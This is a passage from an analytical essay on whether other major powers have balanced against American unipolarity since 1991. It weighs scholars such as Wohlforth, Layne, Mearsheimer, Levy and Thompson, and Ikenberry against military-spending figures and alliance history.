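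China has succeeded more near its own coast than farther away. Brookings' *Getting China Right*, drawing on an earlier model of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, concludes that nobody can realistically predict the winner of several kinds of fight between China and the United States. That is a large change from 1996. Farther from China's coast, the gap remains wide. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023) counts 13 kinds of equipment that give the United States control of the air, the open sea and space, such as aircraft carriers, satellites and heavy transport planes. China had less than 20 percent of the American quantity in eight of them, and more than a third in only two, military satellites and large surface warships. It had 12 nuclear submarines to America's 68, and the American navy could track the Chinese ones in deep water.

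### What Russia and China have not promised each other

A coalition against the United States would almost certainly need both China and Russia. They signed a friendship treaty in 2001 that commits them to consult each other if either faces a threat of aggression. In February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, their presidents declared a friendship with "no limits", and China joined Russia in opposing further NATO enlargement. Their bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019.

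But China and Russia have not promised to fight for each other. Both have made that promise to North Korea, China in 1961 and Russia in 2024, and North Korean soldiers have since fought on Russia's side against Ukraine. The lack of a defence pact between China and Russia is therefore probably deliberate. Before 1914, by contrast, France and Russia had a military convention that specified how many men each would send against Germany.

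In 2005 Brooks and Wohlforth examined the partnership between Russia and China and three other supposed cases of resistance to American power. They found no evidence that fear of American power explained any of them. The other motives they proposed are somewhat persuasive for this partnership. Russian arms factories had lost most of their orders at home after 1991 and needed Chinese customers, and both governments wanted a quiet border. The motives seem different since 2022, because Russia is now fighting an army that the United States has supplied.

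Even so, Chinese support has had limits. Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in 2023 that China did little for Russia in the first year of the war apart from buying its oil. They added that China and Russia are only regional powers, so even together they lack the military reach a real counter-alliance would need. SIPRI reports that Russia now gets restricted components from or through countries that have not imposed sanctions, often at higher prices. Most of Russia's extra spending is going on a war of attrition. For that war it is buying many cheap weapons, such as drones, that are useful against Ukraine but do little to offset American power elsewhere.

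A formal pact may matter less than this comparison suggests. If Russia threatened Europe while China threatened Taiwan, the United States would have to divide its forces even if the two had no agreement. American policymakers worry about this, and their worry is central to the argument that unipolarity has ended.

### Has the forecast come true?

Brooks and Wohlforth accept that the American lead has shrunk, and describe a shift from "total unipolarity" in the 1990s to "partial unipolarity" today. They cite the absence of balancing as part of their evidence that the system is still unipolar. In earlier systems, the strongest states constantly armed and allied against one another. Today, almost all alliances with real security guarantees tie smaller states to the United States, and America's rivals have more reason to fear a hostile coalition than America does.

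Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, objects that a state never had to equal the strongest one to count as a great power. Austria-Hungary was much weaker and technically more backward than Germany in 1914, but it is still counted among the great powers of that year. In his view, a great power is a state that can influence the decisions of other leading states in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. China passes that test with technology that is merely "good enough". He also points out that American officials doubt they can meet their commitments in Europe, Asia and the Middle East at once, and are trying to enlist India and Japan against China.

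Brooks and Wohlforth reply that this standard is far too low. Ukraine has made a good showing against Russia, and Iran and North Korea have influenced American decisions since the 1990s, so all three would qualify. So would several states during the Cold War, which is generally considered bipolar. They also argue that even the worst plausible outcome for Washington, in which Russia keeps about a fifth of Ukraine and China takes Taiwan, would not transform Russia's or China's position in the world.

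Their reply is persuasive about the definition but less so about balancing, since a state can work to offset American power long before it becomes a peer. They agree that Shifrinson describes the constraints on Washington accurately, and that these are tighter than in the 1990s.

Other contributors to the same exchange broadly accepted the figures but doubted that they matter much. Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that the European Union belongs among the major powers, with an economy of $17.8 trillion against China's $19.4 trillion. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that the Union would need a unified defence under a body able to decide quickly, which its members have never been willing to create. Bilahari Kausikan, a former Singaporean diplomat, argued that the world is multipolar because governments increasingly act as though they have choices. But he also expected America's friends to keep it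 as their main partner, so his multipolarity differs from the kind Layne had in mind.

Later work has shifted from counting great powers to explaining why America's adversaries cooperate. Defense Priorities' *The balance of power*, published in 2024, argues that the pursuit of American primacy unites adversaries who want to counterbalance it. The essay from AEI, a think tank much friendlier to American primacy, expresses as much alarm about instability across Europe, the Middle East and Asia, but it blames the adversaries and treats the links between them as a further danger. Both organisations want to change American policy, so neither is a disinterested source on the causes. Spending figures since 2023 don't settle the matter either, because the gap with China has narrowed a little but China still hasn't increased the share of its output that it spends on the military.

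China's rise partly supports Waltz, who had named it as a candidate for great-power status, but Layne's forecast for Japan and Germany has still not come true. The pattern also fits Parent and Rosato's finding that great powers arm against one another much more readily than they ally.

### European rearmament since 2022

The fastest recent military build-up among the major powers outside Russia has been in Europe. NATO's European members spent $559 billion in 2025, more than China and Russia combined. Their spending rose faster that year than at any time since 1953, according to StratPost's report on the SIPRI figures (2026). German spending rose by 24 percent in real terms, to $114 billion, which made Germany the world's fourth-largest spender. Its government has exempted military spending above 1 percent of GDP from the constitutional limit on borrowing and pledged to spend 3.5 percent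 by 2029. Poland already spends 4.5 percent. French spending, however, grew by only 1.5 percent in 2025, and British spending fell by 2 percent.

Europeans are not arming against the United States, though if they were, this would be the largest counterbalancing effort in the world. SIPRI attributes the increase mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to uncertainty over the American guarantee. That uncertainty gives Europeans a reason to arm because they fear that American forces will leave. In 2005 Brooks and Wohlforth cited a similar argument by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who thought that American allies were becoming more independent because they feared Washington might be unreliable in a crisis.

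Washington has also asked for the build-up, and a government rarely presses other states to arm against it. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise spending on defense and related security to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent of GDP going to core military needs. Pentagon planners in 1992 wanted to prevent European-only security arrangements, but the think tank Defense Priorities now argues that the United States should withdraw its troops so that Europeans have to defend themselves.

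Japan similarly launched its current build-up in 2022 because of China and North Korea, and it is buying long-range missiles to counter them. SIPRI's researchers, quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*, add that America's allies in Asia are also responding to doubts about American support and to American pressure to spend more.

If Germany spends 3.5 percent of its output on defence, it will depend less on Washington and could refuse its requests more easily. Germany is not balancing against the United States now, but forces it builds for other purposes would leave it freer to do so later.

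The table below sums up the record. "Present" means that a main purpose of the policy is to offset American forces. "Partial" means that this is one purpose among several, or that states cooperate without promising to fight.

| State | Arming against the United States | Allying against the United States | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Present, mainly in East Asia | Partial | Weapons to keep American forces away from Taiwan; alignment with Russia but no mutual defence pledge |
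| Russia | Partial | Partial | Forces directed at NATO, but most new spending goes on the war in Ukraine; defence treaty with North Korea, none with China |
| Japan | Absent | Absent | Arms against China and North Korea as an American ally |
| Germany | Absent | Absent | Arms against Russia within NATO |
| France | Absent | Absent | Opposed the Iraq war, then rejoined NATO's military command |
| Britain | Absent | Absent | American ally in NATO throughout |
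| India | Absent | Absent | Recent increase driven by conflict with Pakistan; no alliance |

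## Was the American lead too large to offset?

Perhaps the other major powers did not balance against the United States because they lacked the means. Wohlforth made this case in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), when most of his colleagues still thought unipolarity would be brief. He argued that it was both durable and peaceful, because the American lead was so large that governments that disliked it would see no way to end it. In his view, the main threat to unipolarity was that the United States might lose interest in the rest of the world.

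Waltz and Layne expected resistance to grow with the leader's power. Wohlforth thought this was true only up to a point, beyond which more power makes resistance less likely because it is less likely to succeed. He doubted that an alliance could make up the difference, since one state raises and uses military power far more efficiently than several states acting together. He also didn't expect European integration or faster growth elsewhere to produce an equal to the United States soon.

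The argument that the United States was too far ahead to offset is partly true by definition. Wohlforth wrote that a unipolar system is "one in which a counterbalance is impossible". On that definition, no counterbalance could succeed under unipolarity. The argument is informative only if separate evidence shows that other states could not have offset the American lead.

Brooks and Wohlforth's *World Out of Balance* (2008) avoids the problem by defining unipolarity through capabilities alone, then arguing separately that counterbalancing was "prohibitively costly" for everyone else. Like Layne in 2006, Brooks and Wohlforth distinguished an established leader from a rising one, and they argued that balance-of-power theory predicts resistance only to a rising one. Unlike Waltz, they gave their forecast a time frame. They saw no reason to expect outside constraints to stop the United States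 from reshaping the international system over the next two decades, or until about 2028.

### How far ahead was the United States?

Wohlforth argued that earlier leading states had been strong in some areas and weak in others. Victorian Britain had the largest navy and the most advanced industry, but a small army. The Soviet Union had an enormous army but a much smaller economy than America's. After 1991 the United States led in wealth, technology and military strength at once, so a rival could not specialise in whatever the leader lacked.

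The table shows seven major powers' shares of their combined output and military spending in 2006. The figures, which exclude India, come from *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009).

| State | Share of the seven's output | Share of the seven's military spending |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.1% | 65.6% |
| Japan | 15.2% | 5.4% |
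| Germany | 10.1% | 4.6% |
| China | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| Britain | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| France | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Russia | 3.4% | 4.3% |

According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the only leading state in modern history with a larger economy relative to others was the United States itself just after the Second World War, when the other major economies were in ruins. The American military budget was about 4 percent of output, compared with nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970. Washington could therefore afford its lead fairly easily, and it could have spent much more if rivals had tried to catch up.

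The gap had widened since the Soviet collapse. Between 1990 and 1998, the American economy grew by 27 percent, the European Union's by 15 percent and Japan's by 9 percent, according to Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled* (2002). Brooks and Wohlforth put the American share of the major powers' military spending at 47 percent in 1991 and 66 percent in 2006. Ikenberry put the American share of the world's spending on military research at roughly 80 percent, while the 2009 article cites estimates of over half. On either figure, the United States spent more on military research than all other countries combined.

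These figures describe single years, but a government deciding whether to start a twenty-year arms programme also cares about the trend. *Empire Falls*, an essay critical of the case for lasting primacy, makes this objection to the comparison for 2006, when the United States had 28 percent of world output and China had 6 percent, about a fifth as much. China's growth since then supports the objection, as SIPRI's figures for military spending imply that its economy was nearly two-thirds the size of America's in 2025.

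### Why a coalition is weaker than the sum of its members

Suppose that France, Germany, Russia and China had all wanted to reduce American power. Each would have benefited whether or not it had helped to pay for the effort, so each had a reason to leave the expense to the others. This is a collective action problem, and it gets worse as the leader's advantage grows. Germany accounted for less than 5 percent of the seven powers' military spending in 2006. Even doubling its forces would have changed little unless most of the others had doubled theirs too.

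The first state to challenge the leader also has to face it alone for a while. Austria went to war with Napoleon in 1809 and fought almost alone, although it would have preferred to be part of a coalition (Fiammenghi 2011, *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*). It lost and had to give up territory. The United States could punish an early challenger without a war, by closing its market, withholding technology or arming the challenger's neighbours. It could also spend more on its own forces. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that American military spending averaged 7.5 percent of output during the Cold War, so a return to that level would have nearly doubled the budget that a challenger had to match. According to Simms's *Introduction* (2011) to a symposium on their book, China held back partly because it did not want to provoke countermeasures before it was ready.

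Earlier coalitions usually had at least one member that could survive while the others decided whether to join. Britain was that member against Napoleon, because its navy protected it and it was rich enough to subsidise the armies of Austria, Prussia and Russia. After 1991 there was no second great power for others to join. China has since become the obvious candidate, but its growth has alarmed Japan and India, whose support a coalition would need.

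Some simple arithmetic shows how these difficulties add up. It is only an illustration, and does not come from Wohlforth or the other authors. Let s be the leader's share of the major powers' resources, so that the rest have 1 − s between them. If they combine, they lose something to duplicated headquarters, incompatible equipment and mistrust, and can use only a fraction e of what they have. The leader outweighs them when

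s > e(1 − s), which is the same as s > e/(1 + e).

If the allies waste nothing (e = 1), the leader needs more than half of all resources to outmatch them. If they use only 70 percent of their resources (e = 0.7), it needs about 41 percent of the total, and if they use half (e = 0.5), it needs just over a third.

The United States produced 46.1 percent of the seven powers' output in 2006, so it would have outweighed the other six unless they could use at least 86 percent of their combined resources. That share is based on market exchange rates. The same article also gives figures adjusted for what money buys in each country, which put the American share at about 41.5 percent. The six would then have needed to use only 71 percent of their resources. Nobody knows how much they could have used, so the economic figures do not establish that the United States was too strong for the other six to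 match together.

No coalition without Britain and Japan, both American allies, could have offset the American lead, even if its members had cooperated perfectly. The other four powers had 30.5 percent of the seven powers' output at market exchange rates, two-thirds as much as the United States. China and Russia together had little more than a quarter as much as the United States. All six powers together spent only about half as much on their militaries as the United States, so they would have had to arm for years before they could offset its lead.

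Whether the lead was too large to offset therefore depended on whether America's allies would change sides. If they would not, Wohlforth's explanation works well, but we also have to explain why Britain, Japan and Germany preferred to stay allied with the United States.

### Fiammenghi's security curve

Davide Fiammenghi, an Italian political scientist, tried to fit the balancers and the sceptics into one theory. He defines power as a state's capabilities relative to those of others, and security as its probability of survival. In his theory, as a state's power grows, its security rises, then falls, then rises again.

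A weak state gains from becoming stronger. It makes a more useful ally, and its enemies do not yet think it dangerous enough to combine against. As it grows, its allies benefit less from each increase, because they are already safe from their enemies, and they start to worry about its control over them. Some leave, and neutral states join the other side because they see that they will have to submit to the strong state if it wins. Fiammenghi calls the point where these losses begin to outweigh the gains the "security threshold". His examples include Germany, which was stronger in 1908 than in 1887 but less secure, since Bismarck's web of agreements had protected it in 1887. France was safer around 1740, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, than in 1807, when it was the strongest state in Europe.

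Past a second point, the "absolute security threshold", no possible coalition can defeat the leading state. Because opposing it is useless, other states bandwagon, or side with it, and its security rises again. Rome and Macedonia reached this point against the Greek city-states. Fiammenghi thinks that Wohlforth's account of American unipolarity rests on the same idea.

On this view, Layne was wrong about the United States because he reasoned from states on the downward slope of the curve, such as Louis XIV's France, which was strong enough to frighten its neighbours but not to defeat them all. The United States may have passed through that part of the curve very quickly, because it became dominant when its only equal collapsed, not through a long rise that gave others time to organise. The curve also implies that balancing should become worthwhile again if the American share of power falls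 far enough, which agrees with Wohlforth's belief that a balance would eventually return.

Fiammenghi's theory does not fit the record since 1991 well. It assumes that states gain relatively little by building up their own forces, and his account relies mostly on allies and neutrals changing sides. But the great powers that Parent and Rosato studied mostly armed instead, and so has China.

The prediction of bandwagoning is doubtful too. In the symposium on Brooks and Wohlforth's book, Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argued that unipolarity frees the other states as well as the leader. They cannot expect to change the balance of power, so they can ignore it and pursue their short-term interests, which sometimes means opposing the leader. He compared two German chancellors who faced elections. In the early 1980s Helmut Kohl supported the deployment of American missiles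 although most Germans wanted to postpone it. Gerhard Schröder's 2002 campaign against the coming war in Iraq was not balancing, but it was hardly bandwagoning either. Voeten thinks it at least plausible that Schröder felt freer to oppose the war because Germany no longer needed American protection from a rival superpower.

A government also can't use the curve to find where the thresholds are. One can always explain the outcome afterwards by saying that the leader has passed the second threshold if nobody balances, and that it hasn't if somebody does. The theory needs an estimate of the threshold made in advance, and the arithmetic above suggests that it would depend heavily on guesses about cooperation.

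### Control of the sea, air and space

Wealth and budgets are rough measures of what a military can do. *Command of the Commons* (Posen, 2003) looked at what the American budget had bought. The commons are areas that no state owns and everyone uses to get elsewhere: the open sea, space, and the air above the reach of cheap weapons. A state commands them if it can use them freely in wartime and keep others from doing so. Posen thought that the United States could do this worldwide, and that those who had predicted a long period of American dominance had been more accurate than those who expected a quick return to multipolarity.

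Such command makes it harder for rivals to combine. If France and China had formed an alliance in 2003, they could not have sent each other troops or supplies by sea if the United States had opposed it. In the terms used earlier, command of the sea lowers e for any coalition whose members are far apart and raises it for the leader. Posen argued that it let the United States make fuller use of its own and its allies' economic and military strength.

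Barry Posen argued that a much weaker opponent could still put up a serious fight in what he called contested zones, which included city streets, mountains and the air below 15,000 feet. A state that only wants to keep American forces away from its own territory therefore needs far fewer resources than one that wants to offset American power in general. China's missiles and submarines have extended the contested zone far out to sea, so the American lead could be offset near Taiwan even though it was too large to offset worldwide.

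Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying military technology, which Layne had expected to save rising states money, has become much harder. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany began building its own version the following year and soon closed most of the gap. China has had a harder time matching the American F-22 fighter, although it had access to foreign technology and made heavy use of cyber espionage. They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern combat aircraft depends on a great many parts and a great deal of software working together, and much of the knowledge needed to achieve this is in the experience of engineers and firms, which is harder to steal than a design.

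An essay in Foreign Affairs argues that rising states used to have technology about as good as the leader's, so their economic growth turned fairly directly into military strength. On this account, China has to close a gap in technology as well as in size.

The argument is convincing about fighters and submarines, but it may overstate what a challenger needs. Shifrinson thinks "good enough" equipment will do, and notes that China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the world's chips. A state that copies slowly can also look for a cheaper alternative, such as building missiles that can sink aircraft carriers rather than building its own carriers. Whether a leader in AI would be easier or harder to copy is a separate question.

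### Did the others lack the means or the motive?

Simms was surprised that no coalition had formed, since the European Union, China and other powers could together muster enough economic strength to balance the United States "without difficulty". If he is right, they could have offset the American lead but lacked a motive to do so.

The figures for 2006 give him some support. The six other powers in the table had a combined output of about $15.5 trillion, so they could have matched the American military budget of $529 billion by spending 3.4 percent of their output. The United States was spending 4.1 percent of its own. If Washington had returned to its Cold War average of 7.5 percent, they would have needed to spend about 6.4 percent. That is a heavy burden, but the Soviet Union had spent a larger share of its output on its military for decades.

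Matching a year's budget would not have produced equal forces, because the Americans already had decades' worth of ships, aircraft, satellites and trained people. In 2004 they also spent more than six times as much on military research as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. A coalition would have had to hold together and keep spending for a long time, so "without difficulty" is an exaggeration. But for the whole group, political agreement was a bigger barrier than money.

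The two explanations predict different behavior. If governments wanted to balance but found it too expensive, they should at least have taken the cheap steps. Germany and Japan could have asked American troops to leave, which would have cost far less than an arms race and made it harder for the United States to operate in Europe and Asia. They did not, and other countries sought to join NATO. Expense alone does not easily explain this. Fear of losing American protection might, but a government that values the leader's protection is not holding back for lack of means.

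North Korea also fits the cost explanation poorly. It had a tiny economy and good reason to expect punishment, yet it built nuclear weapons. Its government had a strong motive and found a way to defend itself without matching the United States.

China offers the best test because the cost of matching American military spending has fallen so much relative to its economy. To equal the American military budget, China would have had to spend about 20 percent of its output in 2006 but only about 5 percent in 2025. (Money goes further in China, so the true figure was lower in both years.) If cost had been the main thing holding China back, one would expect it to spend a larger share of its output on the military as the cost fell. Instead, that share has stayed at about 1.7 percent since 2016. This counts against a simple version of Wohlforth's argument, though a defender could say that China also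 has to reckon with Japan and other American allies, or that it is waiting until it can catch up with less risk.

Cabinet papers would be better evidence than any of this. If French, German or Japanese records from the 1990s showed ministers discussing how to offset American power and dropping the idea as hopeless, Wohlforth would have a strong case. If the subject hardly came up, or if ministers mostly worried that the Americans would go home, his explanation would be unnecessary, because these governments had never wanted to offset American power. The explanation could also differ between states. Russia in the 1990s objected to much of American policy, but its army could not subdue Chechnya, so lack of means probably explains most of its restraint. Germany was rich and on good terms with Washington, so the size of the American lead explains much less of its restraint.

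## Did oceans make American power less threatening?

Germany and Japan did not ask American troops to leave after 1991, so they evidently did not see the United States as their main danger. One possible reason is that an ocean separates the United States from the main cities of every second-tier power, while most of those powers have a strong neighbour on their own side of it.

### Distance and neighbours

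Proximity is one of Walt's four components of threat. Scholars who follow him argue that oceans make it hard for the United States to use its strength in Europe and Asia, so the major powers there have little reason to fear an American attack. They also argue that because these powers "lie in close proximity to one another", as Walt put it, they worry more about each other than about Washington. This is Layne's summary of their arguments, and he accepts neither.

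The two claims are independent. Japan might fear China most, for example, even if the Pacific did nothing to protect it from the United States. Fear of a neighbour also gives a government a reason to want American help. Ikenberry thinks most of the states that could balance against the United States are in this position, which he calls a "security box", and that Washington can keep them there by playing them off against one another.

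The Cold War provides good evidence for both claims. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union and had a stronger navy, yet Western Europe and Japan allied with it against the Soviet Union, whose army was much closer. Their dislike of communism complicates the comparison, but it can't explain the behaviour of China, which was itself communist. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their common border in 1969, China's fear of the Soviet Union led it to seek better relations with the United States, an ocean away, and Mao Zedong received Richard Nixon in Beijing in 1972.

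Distance alone cannot explain why Japan feared China more than the United States. In 2006 the American military budget was nearly 11 times China's, so, judging by budgets, distance would have had to reduce American strength by more than 90 percent to make China the greater danger to Japan. By 2025 the required reduction had fallen to about 65 percent. Budgets are a crude measure, and American forces are also needed elsewhere, but tens of thousands of American troops were already in Japan. The Japanese government must also have believed that the United States would not attack it.

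### Mearsheimer and the stopping power of water

John Mearsheimer gives the oceans a larger role in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). In his view, armies decide wars between great powers, and an army landing on a defended coast is at a severe disadvantage. It can bring only what its ships can carry, and the defender can gather troops at the landing place. Napoleon and Hitler each dominated most of the European continent, but neither managed to invade Britain. Mearsheimer calls this "the stopping power of water" and concludes that no state can realistically dominate the whole world. A great power can at best dominate its own region and keep any other state from dominating another region. He thinks the United States is the only modern state to have done this.

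Walt and Mearsheimer both expect the oceans to reduce resistance to American power, but they disagree about how much intentions matter. In Walt's theory a distant state can still provoke balancing if it looks aggressive enough. Mearsheimer thinks governments can never be sure of one another's intentions and have to plan for the worst. On his account Germany is safe from the United States, whatever American leaders intend, because an American invasion would be too difficult.

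His argument applies to landings that the defender resists. Most of the American force in the Gulf War arrived in Saudi Arabia with its government's consent, and in 2003 American ground forces invaded Iraq from Kuwait. An ocean is a much smaller obstacle to a state with an ally on the far shore, and the United States has allies across both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

Layne makes roughly this objection. He argues that American power is already onshore in Europe and the Middle East, and onshore or "just over the horizon" in East Asia, so Russia, China and the Islamic world have to live with it. The United States has therefore been able to dominate regions outside its own hemisphere, which Mearsheimer thought water would prevent.

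Layne is right about where American forces are, but they threaten some states more than others. The United States cut its troops in Europe from more than 300,000 at the end of the Cold War to about 100,000 in the mid-1990s. A force that size could not conquer Russia or Germany, though with reinforcements it could overthrow the government of a weaker country. Host governments can also send the troops home. The Philippine senate rejected a new agreement on American bases in 1991, and the Americans left the following year. Russia and China cannot expel the American forces near them, and they are the two second-tier powers that have armed against the United States.

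### Levy and Thompson on armies and navies

The most systematic evidence comes from Jack Levy and William Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), which compared how great powers responded to the leading land power and the leading sea power over about five centuries. Levy and Thompson argued that balance-of-power theory applies to Europe and perhaps to some other continents, but not to the global maritime system. If they are right, the absence of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War does not contradict the theory.

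*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a political scientist's post on the blog American Power, quotes Levy and Thompson at length. They argue that governments care most about their territory and their constitution. A large army can cross a frontier, occupy the country and replace its leaders, while a navy can do much less of this. Sea powers tend to have small armies and build fleets mainly to protect and expand their trade. Other countries may resent the terms on which they trade with the leading sea power, but they resent invasion far more. Levy and Thompson cite Norman Angell, a British writer who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism". He answered that only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

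Angell was writing about his own country in wartime, and many people in India or Egypt would have disagreed with him. Levy and Thompson make a narrower argument about threats to other great powers. Britain conquered weaker states overseas, but in Europe it mainly wanted to stop any one state from controlling enough resources to challenge it at sea.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. For land powers, they look at how far military power in Europe was concentrated in one state. They treat the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today as leading sea powers. Each also had the leading economy of its time,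 and they count economic strength as part of sea power.

They expected states to form coalitions against concentrated land power and to ally with concentrated sea power. A great power might join the leading sea power to get help against a dangerous neighbour, to benefit from its trade, or to share the gains of a war the sea power was likely to win.

The results matched these expectations. Coalitions against a potential hegemon were common in Europe but much rarer in the maritime system. When power in the maritime system was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it. Layne had predicted the opposite in 1993.

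The five centuries include only a handful of leading sea powers. If something else about Britain attracted allies, such as the money it regularly paid them, the many years of British leadership would look like strong evidence about sea power in general.

The results also fit Wohlforth's argument that other states give up when the leader is too far ahead. In 1860, no European army was as far ahead of its rivals as the Royal Navy was. The Heritage Foundation's *Thinking About a Day Without Sea Power* offers both explanations for why many governments have neglected their navies since the Soviet collapse: they either trusted the United States to keep the peace or thought it futile to compete. Futility can explain why states did not oppose the leading sea power, but it explains less well why they allied with it.

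A study of coalitions also misses states that respond by arming. Germany built its battle fleet before 1914 in response to British sea power, and China built anti-ship missiles in response to American sea power, but neither buildup involved an alliance. Since Parent and Rosato found that great powers usually arm instead of allying, Levy and Thompson's result is better evidence about coalitions than about balancing as a whole.

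There are some clear exceptions. England and France attacked the Dutch Republic together in 1672, and France, Spain and the Dutch all fought Britain during the American War of Independence. Levy and Thompson can partly account for these wars, because they expect sea powers to threaten each other more than they threaten land powers, and all these states had large navies. Fear of sea power wasn't the only cause. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, reports from his work on the Anglo-Dutch rivalry that domestic politics played a critical part in turning a commercial quarrel into war.

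The summary also mentions a problem with applying the theory to land powers. Balancing prevented any state from dominating Europe, but it did not stop Qin from dominating China. Levy and Thompson have been working on a book to explain the difference. Until someone explains it, it is safer to treat the frequent coalitions against land powers as a fact about Europe than as a general law.

### Would local rivals have united against a hegemon?

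Layne doubts that quarrels among the Eurasian powers would keep them from opposing the United States, because earlier rivals had put their quarrels aside to stop a hegemon. Britain and Russia competed in the Baltic, in the Near East and on the approaches to India, yet they fought Napoleon together. Before 1914, Britain settled its disputes with France and Russia to contain Germany. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, Winston Churchill allied with Moscow despite his lifelong anti-communism.

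These examples show that rivals can cooperate, but they are poor evidence that rivals would cooperate against the United States. All three coalitions included Britain, a sea power, and opposed a continental power whose army could overrun its neighbours. Levy and Thompson found that coalitions were common against such continental powers.

Layne's other, better argument is that once the Soviet threat had gone, former allies were more likely to see American power as the greater danger. West Europeans had accepted American leadership during the Cold War, often reluctantly, because the United States protected them from the Soviet Union. Levy and Thompson's history does not fully answer him, since many of Britain's continental allies joined it because they feared Louis XIV or Napoleon. After 1991 Europe had no comparable land power, because the Russian army was so weak.

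NATO should have been weakest in the 1990s if fear of neighbours was the main reason America's allies stayed loyal, but it admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. All three had recent experience of Soviet control and good reason to worry that Russia would recover. Germany and France had much less to fear but stayed in the alliance. The regional-rivals argument therefore explains the behaviour of Poland, Japan and India well, but it leaves much of what Germany and France did in the 1990s unexplained.

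Layne also points out that the argument is awkward for supporters of American primacy. If European and Asian powers are so preoccupied with one another, the United States could bring its troops home and let them compete, with little risk that they would combine against it.

### Is the United States a sea power?

Levy and Thompson's results apply to the United States only if it resembles the sea powers they studied, which depends largely on how one defines a sea power. Blagden, Levy and Thompson (2011) debated sea powers and continental powers after the original article appeared.

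Silva and Dawood (2022), in *Great Powers and the Sea*, criticize scholars, including Thompson in earlier work, for confusing sea power with naval power, its military part. Arena Magazine's *Mahanian Mania* describes the historian Andrew Lambert's stricter definition, under which Athens, Venice and Britain were true sea powers because the sea shaped their societies and they depended on it. Rome, Habsburg Spain and Peter the Great's Russia had large navies but remained land powers. The United States is a doubtful case under this definition because it expanded across a continent and its exports were only about a tenth of its output in the 1990s.

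The United States better fits Levy and Thompson's own definition of a sea power, because it has the strongest navy, the largest economy at market exchange rates and a long interest in open markets. But its army is much larger than a typical sea power's. The army had about 700,000 active soldiers in 1991 and later occupied Afghanistan and Iraq.

Levy and Thompson regard air and space power as a modern extension of sea power, but bombers can reach places that warships never could. Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo in 1999 after NATO aircraft, most of them American, had bombed it for 78 days without a ground invasion. Aircraft and missiles cross oceans far more easily than armies do, and software crosses them more easily still. The more a state can achieve by these means, the less the difficulty of landing troops should reassure other states.

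Earlier sea powers did not always reassure other states either. Athens had the strongest navy in Greece in the fifth century BC, and Sparta led a coalition of mostly land powers against it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) quote the Athenian argument that Sparta could never stop the fleet from landing on its coast, building forts there and raiding. They also find that states that invest heavily in sea power project force more widely and start more disputes. The Greek case falls outside the five centuries that Levy and Thompson studied, and Athens took tribute from its allies and crushed their revolts, so it wanted more than access to markets.

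Levy and Thompson expect little resistance to a sea power because it seeks access to markets and leaves other great powers' territory alone. For Germany, Japan, France or India, the United States after 1991 was close to this description, since it did not want their territory and could not easily have conquered them. Iraq and Serbia had much more reason to feel threatened. China is the hardest case for the argument, because the American navy stands between it and Taiwan, which Beijing regards as Chinese territory. China therefore sees American sea power around Taiwan as a threat to its territory, and has concentrated its military build-up there.

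## Did other states trust American intentions?

American troops were stationed in Germany and Japan when the Cold War ended, and neither country seems to have feared them. Scholars disagree about why, and American conduct has changed enough since January 2025 to test their explanations.

### Ikenberry's institutional argument

The political scientist John Ikenberry thinks institutions made American power safe for other states to live with. In *After Victory* (2000), he describes a state that has just won a great war and gained a "windfall" of power. It can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order they will accept. Weaker states hesitate to tie themselves to a leader that may later dominate or abandon them, so the leader has to win them over by joining institutions that limit its own freedom. It gives up some immediate gains, and in return the others commit to an order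 that suits it. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, which lets a party accept losing an election because the winner can't use one victory to ruin it permanently.

He thinks the United States went further in this direction after 1945 than any earlier victor, through NATO, the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and its treaty with Japan. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he argued that these commitments explain why the alliances outlived the Soviet threat.

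He also thinks American domestic politics reassures other states. In *Strategic Reactions to American Preeminence* (2003), a paper for the US National Intelligence Council, he pointed out that foreign governments have "voice opportunities", meaning they can influence how the United States uses its power by lobbying in Washington. The press and the opposition party help outsiders judge how serious a policy is, and the separation of powers makes it harder for any one leader to turn on other countries abruptly.

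Ikenberry's boldest example is Moscow's acceptance of a united Germany inside NATO in 1990. He argues that Soviet leaders gave way partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness. Layne cites a less flattering account of the same negotiations by Stephen Sestanovich, a former American diplomat, who says that American "consultation" with allies usually meant listening respectfully and then mostly or entirely ignoring them. The Soviet economy was also failing, so Moscow may have had little choice.

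In 2003 Ikenberry predicted that other states would cooperate more if Washington acted through agreed rules and resist more if it acted alone. But he did not expect the major powers to form an opposing coalition, even if Washington kept antagonising them as it had over Iraq. These predictions are hard to refute, because they allow for any amount of resistance short of a coalition. He also thought Washington was unlikely to go far towards an "imperial" policy, because the drawbacks would be too great.

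His argument explains allies' behaviour better than adversaries'. According to Democracy Journal's *A World of Our Making*, the American-led order was centred in the West, and farther out it gave way to more traditional great-power domination. China therefore had much less reason than Germany to feel protected by institutions.

### Restraint, shared benefits and limited threat

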